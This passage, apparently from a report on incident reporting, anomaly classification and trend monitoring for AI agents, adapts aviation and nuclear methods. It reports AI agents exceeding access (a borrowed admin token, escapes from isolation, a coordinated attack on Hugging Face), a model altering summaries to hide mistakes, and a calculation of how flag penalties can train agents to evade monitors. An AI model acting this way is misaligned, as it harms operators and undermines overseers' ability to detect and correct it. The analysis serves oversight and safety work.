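An operator could adapt the FAA's conditions by promising not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, such as giving an agent an access token with too many permissions. The promise would exclude crimes and deliberate sabotage. It should cover harmful events as well as near misses, because the operator needs to hear about harmful events fastest and has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate them.

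Hiding the reporter's identity is harder than in aviation. A trajectory usually contains a user name, a time and the files someone was working on, so colleagues could identify the engineer even after the team receiving the report removed the name from the form. That team could therefore keep the full trajectory and give other engineers only the steps they need. Airlines similarly use a gatekeeper when they monitor flight data.

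A dispute at OpenAI shows why it is important to settle the terms for reporting beforehand. On 1 October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher, and that its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three deny breaking any rules.

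Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, had been its main technical contact with METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers fear the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. OpenAI says it remains "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

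The public accounts do not establish who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who reads the public accounts cannot tell exactly which conversations with an outside investigator would be safe. A pilot, by contrast, can check the FAA's conditions before filing a report. An operator could offer similar certainty by writing down which outside bodies its staff may speak to, what they may share and who will answer questions about borderline material. It should do this before an investigation begins, because a limit introduced later may look like retaliation.

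Reporters should get a receipt immediately, then the decision and the reason for it when the review closes. A user who reported a wrong refund might learn that the operator had corrected it and added a check. Unlike NASA, an operator can tell reporters the outcome, provided the receiving team keeps their contact details confidential instead of deleting them.

According to *Gulf News*, OpenAI's framework aims for publication within six business days if a case needs little further work and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex cases. Employees can ask for a case to be published, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An operator could also set a deadline for replying to whoever reported each case, even if the reply is only that the investigation continues.

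An operator can test the reporting system with the method used in the hospital studies. Reviewers would read a random sample of trajectories from projects with many near misses, list the events that staff had a chance to notice, and count how many of those staff reported. If staff reported 5 of 50, a month with few reports would not mean that few near misses had occurred. This method cannot measure how often staff report effects that are never logged.

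### When a flag becomes a training penalty

Punishing a pilot for a reported mistake may discourage the next report. Something similar can happen with an agent, whether or not it fears punishment. Developers train many models by scoring each attempt at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they subtract points whenever a monitor flags an attempt, the score improves when the agent stops misbehaving, but also when it misbehaves in a way the monitor misses.

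A simple calculation shows when the second outcome is likely. Suppose an honest attempt scores *h* on average and a forbidden shortcut scores *b*, which is higher. The monitor flags the shortcut with probability *d*, and each flag costs *p* points. The shortcut then scores *b* − *p* × *d* on average, and beats the honest attempt when

*d* < (*b* − *h*) ÷ *p*

With *h* = 0.6, *b* = 1 and *p* = 1, the shortcut scores higher than honest work if the monitor catches it less than 40% of the time. An open shortcut that the monitor catches 90% of the time scores 0.1. A disguised one that it catches 10% of the time scores 0.9, so training would favour the disguised shortcut over both the open one and honest work. This can happen only if the model sometimes produces the disguised version during training, which is more likely in a long training run.

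A larger penalty helps up to a point. With *p* = 10, the disguised shortcut scores 0, which is less than honest work scores. But a shortcut disguised well enough that the monitor catches it less than 4% of the time would still outscore honest work. Deleting flagged trajectories from the training data has a similar weakness, because it leaves in the misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Penalties can also make an agent's reports on itself less reliable. If a developer lowers an agent's score whenever it admits to deleting the wrong file, training favours agents that don't report the mistake.

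Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalised models hid their cheating, which suggests that the problem is real. According to *ITPro*, OpenAI's September reports include a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered summaries of its work to cover up mistakes. That account does not show that a penalty caused the concealment.

The US agencies call their approach to this problem "training-safe recovery". *National Law Review* reports that they advise developers to recover from a training incident without reinforcing the behaviour or making future misbehaviour harder to detect. Resuming training as if nothing had happened could reinforce the behaviour, since the model may have earned a high score for the actions that caused the incident, while penalising every flagged run could make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

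The developer can avoid both problems by removing what made the shortcut beneficial. If an agent raised its score by reading an answer file, the developer can move the file and discard the scores from the affected runs. In the calculation, this brings *b* down to *h* or below, so the agent no longer gains anything from a disguise. If training has already rewarded the behaviour, the developer may also need to restore a version of the model saved before the incident. The agencies' advice to rebuild from verified model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) allows for this.

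A developer that uses flags in training should keep a second, different monitor whose results never affect the score or the choice of model. If the first monitor's flags fall from 200 a week to 20 while the second's fall only from 200 to 150, the agent has probably learned to avoid the first monitor more than it has learned to behave.

Most operators do not train the models they use, but many send failure logs back to the developer. They should ask how the developer will use those logs, and get its written agreement not to penalize the model in training for flagged behavior without checking whether the model learns to hide that behavior.

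## Classifying an anomaly

Once an event is recorded, someone has to decide how much attention it needs. The label "known issue" is tempting because it is often true, even of events that people know well but don't understand, such as the space shuttle's foam loss. An operator can avoid confusing familiarity with understanding by asking separately whether the event is familiar, what caused it and what harm it could do. The operator can then score the event by the harm that could have followed and by what prevented it.

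Aviation and nuclear regulators already score harmless events, and their methods are public. The three questions below and the disposition rules adapt those methods for AI agents, and no operator has published a trial of the adapted versions.

### Three separate questions

Staff answer these questions about each anomaly:

1. Has it happened before?
2. Does anyone know the cause?
3. Does something tested limit the worst credible harm?

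To find out whether an anomaly has happened before, staff should search the logs for the same route to harm, since the same dangerous action can produce different error messages. Earlier cases show roughly how often the event occurs, but they are never a reason to treat it as less serious.

Engineers know the cause of an event when they can make it appear and disappear. Suppose they suspect that a misleading configuration file sends an agent to the live database. They rebuild the situation in a sandbox, and the agent goes to the wrong database in 20 of 100 runs. After they correct the file, it does so in none of 100. The file clearly mattered, but no failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

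An investigator who finds that an agent misunderstood a request still has to find out what in the training, instructions, tools or information led to the misunderstanding before the cause counts as known. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the incident, but hold that these errors arise from system and contextual factors. Sometimes a single change explains an anomaly, and a developer can test this explanation by reversing the change. In May 2025, for example, xAI's Grok chatbot brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to a modification of the chatbot's standing instructions. The test is harder when several changes may have acted together, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

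Nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a given output, so a strict reading of the second question would leave every record open indefinitely. The operator only needs to know what to change and how much difference the change makes. When OpenAI reworded the instructions that had encouraged an agent to work around access restrictions, similar events became rarer but did not stop. Under this scheme, those instructions would count as one known cause, and the record would stay open for the remaining events.

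A limit on harm has to hold whatever the agent does. Examples are read-only access to a database and a backup in a separate account, provided staff have recently restored data from it. The agent's task is not a limit, because an agent given a harmless task can still do any damage its access allows. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that received an innocent request and had remote access to the user's machine, where it made unintended changes that left the computer unusable.

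The answers combine as follows.

| Happened before | Cause known | Harm limited | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Stop agents from taking this kind of action, escalate the same day and investigate |
| No | No | Yes | Investigate by a set date; the agent may keep working within the limit |
| No | Yes | No | Fix the cause, and cut the agent's access until a test establishes a limit |
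| No | Yes | Yes | Fix the cause, search old logs for missed cases, then close |
| Yes | No | No | Stop this kind of action and escalate at once; never close while the cause is unknown |
| Yes | No | Yes | Escalate; the agent may keep working within the limit; never close while the cause is unknown |
| Yes | Yes | No | Cut the agent's access, and find out why nobody removed the cause earlier |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Count it, and close it as fixed, explained or accepted for a stated time |

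The table ranks a familiar event with an unknown cause above a new one, though many teams would do the opposite. A repeat shows that the earlier investigation failed or never took place, and that the conditions for the event still exist. The foam loss on STS-112 would have fallen in the fifth row, and NASA could have launched the next shuttle only if someone senior had decided to override the stop.

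Someone with authority may still let the agent run while the record is open. That operational decision should not change whether the record marks the event as understood. If the record closes when the agent gets permission to continue, the next person to see the event will find a closed case and assume someone solved it.

### How aviation scores a harmless event

A working group called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed Event Risk Classification. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), describes the method. The assessor asks what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and then how effective the remaining barriers were between the event and that accident. The assessor uses the two answers to find the event's cell in the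 working group's matrix.

| Most credible accident | Effective barriers left | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths) | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major (one or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores rise steeply, so a long list of trivial events does not easily outweigh one that nearly destroyed an aircraft. They also depend heavily on the first judgement. An assessor would have given the foam strike on STS-112 a score of 2,500 if they believed that foam could destroy an orbiter, and 1 if they believed that it was harmless.

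Asking for the "most credible" outcome is a milder test than NASA's worst-case test for close calls. European law uses a standard between the two, the "worst likely" outcome. *The common European risk classification scheme*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out the legal method. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) notes that the European scheme follows the core principles of Event Risk Classification and rates an occurrence's risk, not its actual outcome.

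The European scheme replaces the general judgement about barriers with a sum. It lists eight barriers in order, with weights from 5 for the design of aircraft and equipment down to 1 for late recovery. The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that would have worked. Earlier barriers don't count because they had already failed to stop the event. The total gives a barrier score from 0 to 9, where a low score means that little protection remained.

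Suppose two airliners, each carrying more than 100 people, are converging and a collision warning makes the crews turn away. Warning systems have a weight of 3. Late recovery and "protections", which come after them, have a weight of 1 each. If the assessor assumes that both would have held, the total is 5 and the event falls in the yellow band, with a value of 1,000. If the assessor assumes that both had failed, the total is 3 and the event falls in the red band, with a value of 10,000.

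Assessors must mark whether they know or only assume that each barrier remained or failed. Operators of agents should do the same, because it shows later readers which parts of the score are guesses. But the European sum gives assumed barriers the same weight as known ones, and its definition of "protections" includes "providence", or luck. For agents, counting only tested barriers is safer.

ICAO lists several weaknesses of Event Risk Classification. Nobody has reviewed the process since 2010, and the working group no longer meets. The method is based on a linear model in which one failure leads to the next, and judging the barriers is still partly subjective. An organisation also has to work out first which barriers apply to its operations. According to ICAO, the method's designers did not intend it for industries other than aviation, so using it for agents is an adaptation.

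### How the nuclear industry estimates what might have followed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a probability instead of categories such as "minimal". It set up its accident sequence precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). An expert committee had recommended precursor analyses the year before.

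The method, set out in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), runs roughly as follows.

1. A nuclear plant reports an event, such as a failed pump or an unplanned shutdown.
2. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory compare the report with a list of criteria. About 85% of reports go no further.
3. An analyst takes the NRC's computer model of that plant and enters what failed. Equipment that did not fail keeps its usual chance of failing.
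4. The model calculates the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core.

The NRC rates an event that upset the plant's operation, such as a shutdown, by its conditional core damage probability. It rates equipment that was out of order while the plant ran normally by the increase in the probability of core damage over that period. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

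With agents too, the analyst gives a barrier that worked no credit beyond its usual reliability, because it might have failed on another day. Anthropic's permission check blocked the mass kill, but it misses about 11% of dangerous commands, so an estimate for the mass kill should start from that figure.

In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head. Analysts also found that debris might have clogged an emergency sump and that some pumps might have failed when needed. The reactor core was not damaged, but the NRC estimated under its precursor programme that these problems together increased the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. This programme combines all the faults present, whatever their cause, while another NRC programme assesses one failing by the plant at a time.

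A combination of faults can matter more than any single fault. In an example from the NRC, an emergency generator turns out to have been inoperable for a month, and the plant had taken a second generator out of service for five days of that month. Either outage might be tolerable alone, but for those five days the plant was without two of the generators it would need in a power failure.

The score also does not depend on whether anyone was at fault. When a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, an NRC review could not attribute the failure to any failing by the plant's owner. The precursor analysis still put the increase in the probability of core damage at one in 100,000 for one reactor and half that for the other, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An agent may do something dangerous even when every engineer followed the rules, so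 the absence of fault would be a poor reason to close the record.

The NRC's threshold for classing an event that upsets a plant as a precursor varies by plant, because the NRC compares the event with a standard kind of serious shutdown at the same plant. In 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford, in Louisiana, led to a shutdown with a core damage probability of 6 in a million. The NRC did not class it as a precursor, because the figure for the standard shutdown at Waterford was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas did count, although its probability was only 4 in a million. An operator of AI agents that set its threshold in a similar way would give its riskiest agents the most lenient standard, so a single threshold for all agents is better.

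Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Reviewers screened out 141 of them, and analysts studied the other 24. The NRC counted ten precursors for the year, one of which had no such report. Over the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would weight them the same as the others.

### The chance of harm from one agent event

Operators of agents have no equivalent of the NRC's plant models, but they can make a much simpler estimate. The figures here are illustrative.

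Suppose an agent decides to run a command that would delete customer records. Two barriers remain. The agent reviews each command before running it, and this review misses 1 dangerous command in 10. A separate monitor misses 1 in 20. If the barriers fail independently, and if harm follows whenever both fail, then

chance of harm given the event = 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200, or 0.5%

Independence is doubtful if the agent and the monitor run on the same model. The agent may approve the command because it takes a live storage volume for a test one, and a monitor with the same habits may read the same file name and draw the same conclusion. The general formula is

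chance of harm = chance that the review fails × chance that the monitor fails when the review has failed

| Monitor's miss rate on commands that the review missed | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent barriers) | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% |

The monitor misses 1 dangerous command in 20 overall in every row, and the rows differ only in how much its mistakes overlap with the agent's. In the last row, the worst case, the monitor misses only commands that the review has already missed. An operator that tested each barrier alone would find the same two failure rates in all three cases and could underestimate the danger tenfold.

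*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models share mistakes. It compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. The 60% figure does not carry over to shell commands, which are very different from multiple-choice questions, but it is a reason to doubt that a monitor from another developer would be fully independent.

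An operator can test how often the agent's own review and the monitor miss the same dangerous commands. The operator plants dangerous commands in a sandbox, collects the first hundred that the agent's review lets through, and gives those to the monitor. If the monitor normally misses about 5% of dangerous commands, about five misses would suggest that the two checks fail independently. About 20 would mean that the chance of harm is four times the estimate that assumes independence. A barrier that doesn't involve a model, such as a database permission, is less likely to share the agent's mistake, though someone may have set the permission incorrectly.

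### Three events from a coding agent

The following events are invented, and so are the numbers.

In the first case, a coding agent cleans up after a task and deletes 40 scratch files when it should have deleted four. Staff have seen this before and traced it to a careless pattern in the clean-up instructions. The agent's sandbox holds only scratch files, and a test has confirmed that the agent cannot write outside it.

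In the second case, the agent tries to change the structure of the live customer database, and a permission check blocks the command. This has never happened before. Engineers find that a test configuration points to the live database, and they can trigger or prevent the event by editing it. The check misses 1 such command in 10. The database also refuses structural changes outside maintenance hours, but a faulty setting switches that rule off about 1 day in 20. If both safeguards had failed, the company would have lost up to an hour of orders, because it keeps hourly backups in a separate account and restored one last month.

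In the third case, the agent gets an authentication error, finds an administrator's token in another project's files and uses it to read a log, then finishes the task correctly. Staff have seen this five times and do not know why the agent does it in some sessions but not others. With the token, the agent could also have deleted the live database and its backups.

The operator has to redefine the aviation matrix's rows before using it. Here "catastrophic" means a permanent loss of customer data, "major" means a loss of data that the operator can mostly restore, and "minor" means repeated work.

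| | Scratch files | Live database | Borrowed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened before | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cause known | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm limited | Yes | Yes, to an hour of orders | No |
| Chance of worst credible harm | Negligible | 0.5% if the barriers are independent | Unknown |
| Cell in the matrix | Minor, effective barriers | Major, limited barriers | Catastrophic, no effective barrier |
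| Score | 2 | 21 | 2,500 |
| Treatment | Rewrite the instructions and close | Correct the configuration, search old logs and close | Withdraw the token, stop agents from using tokens they find, escalate and keep open |

Of the three, only the blocked change to the database is likely to raise an alarm. The borrowed token scores more than a hundred times higher, though the user saw only a finished task. Only the agent's choice to read and not delete protected the database. An operator could estimate how reliable that choice is by giving agents such a token in a sandbox and counting destructive commands. Until then, the operator should assume that there was no barrier.

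The scores are useful for deciding which event to investigate first. They don't show that the third event was exactly 1,250 times as dangerous as the first, because the working group chose its weights for aircraft.

### How far raters agree

These scores depend on people's judgements about things that did not happen, so two competent raters may disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

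kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two engineers each rate the same 50 events as high or low, and each calls 15 of them high. They agree on 40 events, or 80%. Raters who called 30% of events high at random would agree 58% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

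In medicine, Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider tested a standard index for medication errors in *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) and found a kappa of 0.61. The index mostly records what happened to the patient. Raters have more room to disagree about potential harm, since they have to imagine it.

A closer comparison comes from computer security, where people use the detailed Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate a software flaw by what an attacker could do with it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they applied parts of it inconsistently to common kinds of flaw. When 59 people rated the same flaws again in a later survey, 68% of them gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones.

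Comparable figures for agent events are lacking. A second reviewer checked all 487 records in the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues but could see the existing labels, so the researchers did not report agreement statistics. They marked 113 records as debatable about who or what had acted. Of the events they attributed to an agent's action, 33% had caused real harm. Deciding all the debatable cases one way or the other would have put that share between 27% and 42%.

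AI raters can score every flagged session, as OpenAI's monitor does when it assigns severity levels. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That is weak evidence that an AI rater can do the different task of estimating how much an agent could have destroyed with a borrowed token. An AI rater that uses the same model as the agent may also accept the agent's mistaken view of the situation.

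An operator can test its raters before relying on them by having two people and the AI rater independently score the same 50 old records. The operator then looks at what they disagreed about, since it can settle whether a backup existed by checking the backup, but needs a better definition if the raters understood "major" differently. When raters disagree about a live event, the higher score should stand until they settle the facts.

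### Rules for a disposition

Staff will often want to lower a score after a closer look, and they will sometimes be right. They should base the change only on evidence about the cause or the limit on harm, not on how many times the event has ended harmlessly, because that number depends on luck as well as safety.

The NRC's published reasons for dismissing events include a good example from the Dresden plant in Illinois. In November 2023, workers there found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system and declared the system inoperable. A technical evaluation then showed that this amount of air would not have prevented the system from working, so the NRC concluded that the event was not a precursor. The evaluation examined what the air could do to the pipes and pumps, whereas the argument for flying after STS-112 relied on 112 earlier flights.

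The NRC also has a second analyst and a branch chief review every event that passes the initial screening, even if the calculated risk is below the threshold. Analyses above the threshold also go to more senior managers, and then to the plant's owner for comment. An operator that reviewed only its most serious classifications would not find the events it had wrongly dismissed.

The table adapts these practices for agents. The 90 days are a starting point that no study supports.

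| Disposition | Evidence | Who signs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The old set-up still produces the event in repeated sandbox runs and the corrected one does not | An engineer from another team | Until the model, scaffold or permissions change |
| Explained | Staff can make the event appear and disappear, and a test has shown that it can do no serious harm | An engineer from another team | Until the model, scaffold or permissions change |
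| Accepted for a stated time | A known cause, a tested limit on harm and a written estimate of the chance of harm | A manager who can stop the agent and is not responsible for the project's deadlines | 90 days at most |
| Left open | Any gap in the evidence for the others | The same manager, who decides whether the agent may run in the meantime | Until someone supplies the missing evidence, with a review at least every month |

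An acceptance should end early if the model, the scaffold or the agent's permissions change, because the tests behind it covered a different system. It should also end if the event happens more often than the signed estimate or its harm exceeds the stated limit.

There needs to be a consequence when the acceptance of an anomaly expires. NASA set a deadline for explaining the STS-112 foam loss and then moved it past the next two missions. Nuclear plants have stricter rules. Their licences allow them to run with a given safety system out of service for a limited time, after which they generally have to shut the reactor down. At the Hatch plant in Georgia, the limit for one emergency cooling system was 14 days, and staff restored it in about four hours. Similarly, an agent should automatically lose access to the tool concerned if nobody renews the acceptance. A renewal should require new evidence,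 and a second renewal should need approval from someone more senior.

Whoever signs an acceptance should first read the list of others in force. In the earlier example with two barriers, one manager might let a team run without the monitor for a week, which raises the chance of harm from 0.5% to 10%. Another might let the agent skip its own review to save time, which by itself raises the chance to 5%. If the two permissions overlap for even a day, neither barrier protects the customer records from a bad command that day, though neither manager agreed to remove both.

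The same check applies to records that are already closed. The NRC does not redo a finished analysis when a later report reveals another fault from the same period, although it can consider the overlap when analysing the later one. An operator's records are easier to search, so the operator can reopen any anomaly whose closure relied on a barrier later found to be broken. This requires each disposition to name the barriers it depends on.

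## Tracking repeated small anomalies and escalating them

Staff can classify every anomaly correctly and still miss a growing danger, because each score describes a single event. An event that scores 2 on the aviation matrix needs little attention by itself, but the operator should know if such events now happen 400 times a month, or twice as often as they did in the spring. To find out, someone has to count similar events and compare the count with what is normal for that agent.

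### Which events belong together

Software can easily group events by symptom, such as the same error message or command, but one cause can produce many symptoms. In late July 2026, Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. The four companies disclosed the breaches separately, so anyone counting announcements would have counted four problems. Irregular considers the breaches a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

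Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that in the exercise whose invented company name matched a real domain, the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Leaving the simulation was therefore a rare symptom of a flaw that every run with that set-up shared.

Grouping by cause can also make a problem look smaller than it is. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one incident. Irregular had not published a total. An operator should report both the number of causes it has found and the number of runs each has affected. In Anthropic's review, the matching name accounts for four of the six runs, while all six depended on the open internet connection. Each cause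 should have its own group because engineers can fix them separately, and one event can belong to both groups.

Events that look alike may need separate groups. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that conflating the three organisations' disclosures "will lead to the wrong remediation". OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated environment, Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so repairing a flaw in the isolation would not have helped AISI.

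Until staff know what caused a set of events, they can group the events by how they could lead to harm and regroup them later. They should not call the events isolated before then. Reuters found more than 24 internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. One employee realised that Muse had read a private message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A Meta spokesman described such behaviour as "isolated incidents". That description would be fair if the events had different causes and were rare relative to the number of sessions, but the number of posts doesn't show whether either is true.

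### Rates and counts

Suppose an operator's runs rise from 10,000 a month to 26,000, and events of one kind rise from 6 to 13. The count has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.5 per 1,000 runs, so the agent has probably not become worse. The operator now faces 13 chances of harm a month instead of 6, however, so it needs to track both the count and the rate. If sessions are also getting longer, events per thousand tool calls will be a better measure than events per run.

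Now suppose the number of runs stays at 10,000. The operator expects 6 events, based on a long record, and sees 13. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them when the expected number is λ:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

With λ = 6, the chance of 13 or more anomalies in a month is about 0.9%. At a steady rate, a month this bad would occur less than once in nine years on average, so someone should check whether something has changed.

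The operator is probably tracking more than one kind of event, though. If it tracks 50 independent groups and expects 6 events a month in each, the chance that at least one group reaches 13 in a given month by luck is about 36%. Thirteen events are therefore stronger evidence of a problem in a group that staff were already worried about than in one they singled out because its count was the highest.

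The formula also fails if one bad run produces many events. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) notes that AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, all in just 10 of 122 runs. Actions in the same run may share a cause, and counting all 19 as independent events would exaggerate how widespread the behaviour was. It is safer to count the runs with at least one event, which here were 8% of the total.

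### Control charts

A control chart plots a rate over time with a limit on what chance would normally produce. Walter Shewhart devised the method in 1924 for factory inspection at Western Electric. For events per run, the upper limit is

upper limit = *u* + 3 × √(*u* ÷ *n*)

where *u* is the average rate during a baseline period and *n* is the number of runs in the month being checked. With 6 events per 10,000 runs as the baseline and 10,000 runs in the month, the limit is 13.3 events. A month with 13 events falls just inside it, and a month with 14 falls outside. By chance alone, a count of 14 or more would occur in about 0.4% of months. If the operator had 40,000 runs, the limit would fall from 1.33 to 0.97 events per 1,000 runs, because a larger sample varies less.

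A very low count can also be a warning. If 6 events are expected in a month, the probability of seeing none is about 0.25%. Staff should check that the monitor is still running before they treat the low count as an improvement.

Shewhart's chart judges each month separately, so it is slow to notice a modest but lasting increase. If the true rate rose from 6 events a month to 9, it would take more than 13 months on average to produce a count of 14. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), is faster because it carries the excess forward:

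*S* this month = the larger of 0 and (*S* last month + events this month − *k*)

The chart starts at zero and raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen level, *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the normal count and the count the operator wants to detect. For Poisson counts of 6 and 9, the best value is (9 − 6) ÷ ln(9 ÷ 6), or about 7.4. If the number of runs changes, *k* should change in proportion.

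In this invented example, *h* is 10.

| Month | Events | Events minus 7.4 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 12 | 4.6 | 11.0 (alarm) |

No month reaches 14 events, so the Shewhart chart never signals. Yet over the six months the operator saw 55 events when it expected 36. With these settings, the cumulative-sum chart takes about seven months on average to detect a lasting rise from 6 to 9 events a month. Both charts give a false alarm roughly once every few hundred months for each group.

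Seven months is a long time to run a faulty agent, but the delay is shorter when there are more events to count. An operator that normally sees 60 events a month would have a Shewhart limit of about 83, so a 50% rise to 90 would probably cross it in the first month. For rare events that could do serious harm, no chart will be fast enough, and the operator has to act on the first one.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

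The limits above depend on what the operator treats as normal. Many alarms use a rolling baseline, such as the average of the last three months. This suits an operator whose work changes for legitimate reasons, and it catches sudden jumps. But it can miss gradual growth completely, because the baseline rises along with the rate.

Suppose a rate starts at 10 events per 10,000 runs and grows 15% a month. One alarm fires when the rate reaches 50% above its average for the previous three months, and another fires when it reaches 50% above the starting rate.

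| Month | Rate | Rolling alarm level | Fixed alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 15 (alarm) |
| 6 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 15 |
| 12 | 53.5 | 61.1 | 15 |

The fixed alarm fires in month three. The rolling alarm never fires, because the current rate stays only about 31% above the recent average. After a year, the rate is more than five times its starting level. Even growth of 23% a month, which multiplies the rate by twelve in a year, would not set off the rolling alarm.

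A fixed baseline can show that things have become worse, but not that the earlier level was acceptable. NASA's "acceptable level" of foam damage in 1997 was such a baseline. The baseline should come from a period whose rate someone has examined and accepted under the rules for dispositions. Staff should reset it only with a signed reason, and should keep the original line on the chart. Otherwise each model update may bring a new baseline, and four updates that each raise the rate by 40% would nearly quadruple it without any single comparison looking alarming.

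Small anomalies can also recur for a long time outside the operator's own systems. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, describe about 30,000 scans, potentially by AI agents, on a web security service between November 2025 and September 2026. They conclude that agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access. The evidence is stronger from 6 March 2026 onward, and they link only some of the activity to agents from OpenAI. The service's owners would have learned very little from a single scan, but the pattern began at least two months before the earliest of the agent incidents that others had already reported.

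### How small risks add up

A steady rate can be dangerous too. If each event has a chance *p* of causing harm and there are *n* independent events, then

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The blocked change to a live database in the previous examples had a 0.5% chance of causing harm if the barriers were independent. With 40 such events a month, the chance that at least one causes harm is 18% in a month and about 91% in a year. If the barriers tend to fail together and the true chance is 5% per event, the chance of harm in a single month is 87%.

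To keep the yearly risk at 1% with 480 events, the operator would need barriers that let through only about one event in 48,000. Removing the cause is usually more realistic than building barriers that good.

A manager who accepts a risk should limit the acceptance to a set number of events as well as a set period. If the manager is willing to accept a 5% chance of losing an hour of orders, and each event has a 0.5% chance of causing that loss, the limit is ten events. The acceptance should end after the tenth event, even if all ten were harmless.

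Events are not always independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated shared messages, and about 700 joined the attack. If harms come in clusters, the operator will have more harm-free months than the formula predicts, but the months with harm will be much worse. The expected number of harms stays the same, at 2.4 a year in the example, so six months without harm would be less reassuring than it looked.

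### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Charts need weeks or months of data, so they can be too slow to catch anomalies that repeat within days. In October 2026, agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs repeatedly reached a live website they were supposed to leave alone, and the important repeats came within three days.

The company was testing how agents behave when they cannot complete a task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs says that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the safeguards in the model's programming interface switched on, but Epoch AI has not independently verified this. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* gives the fullest sequence of events:

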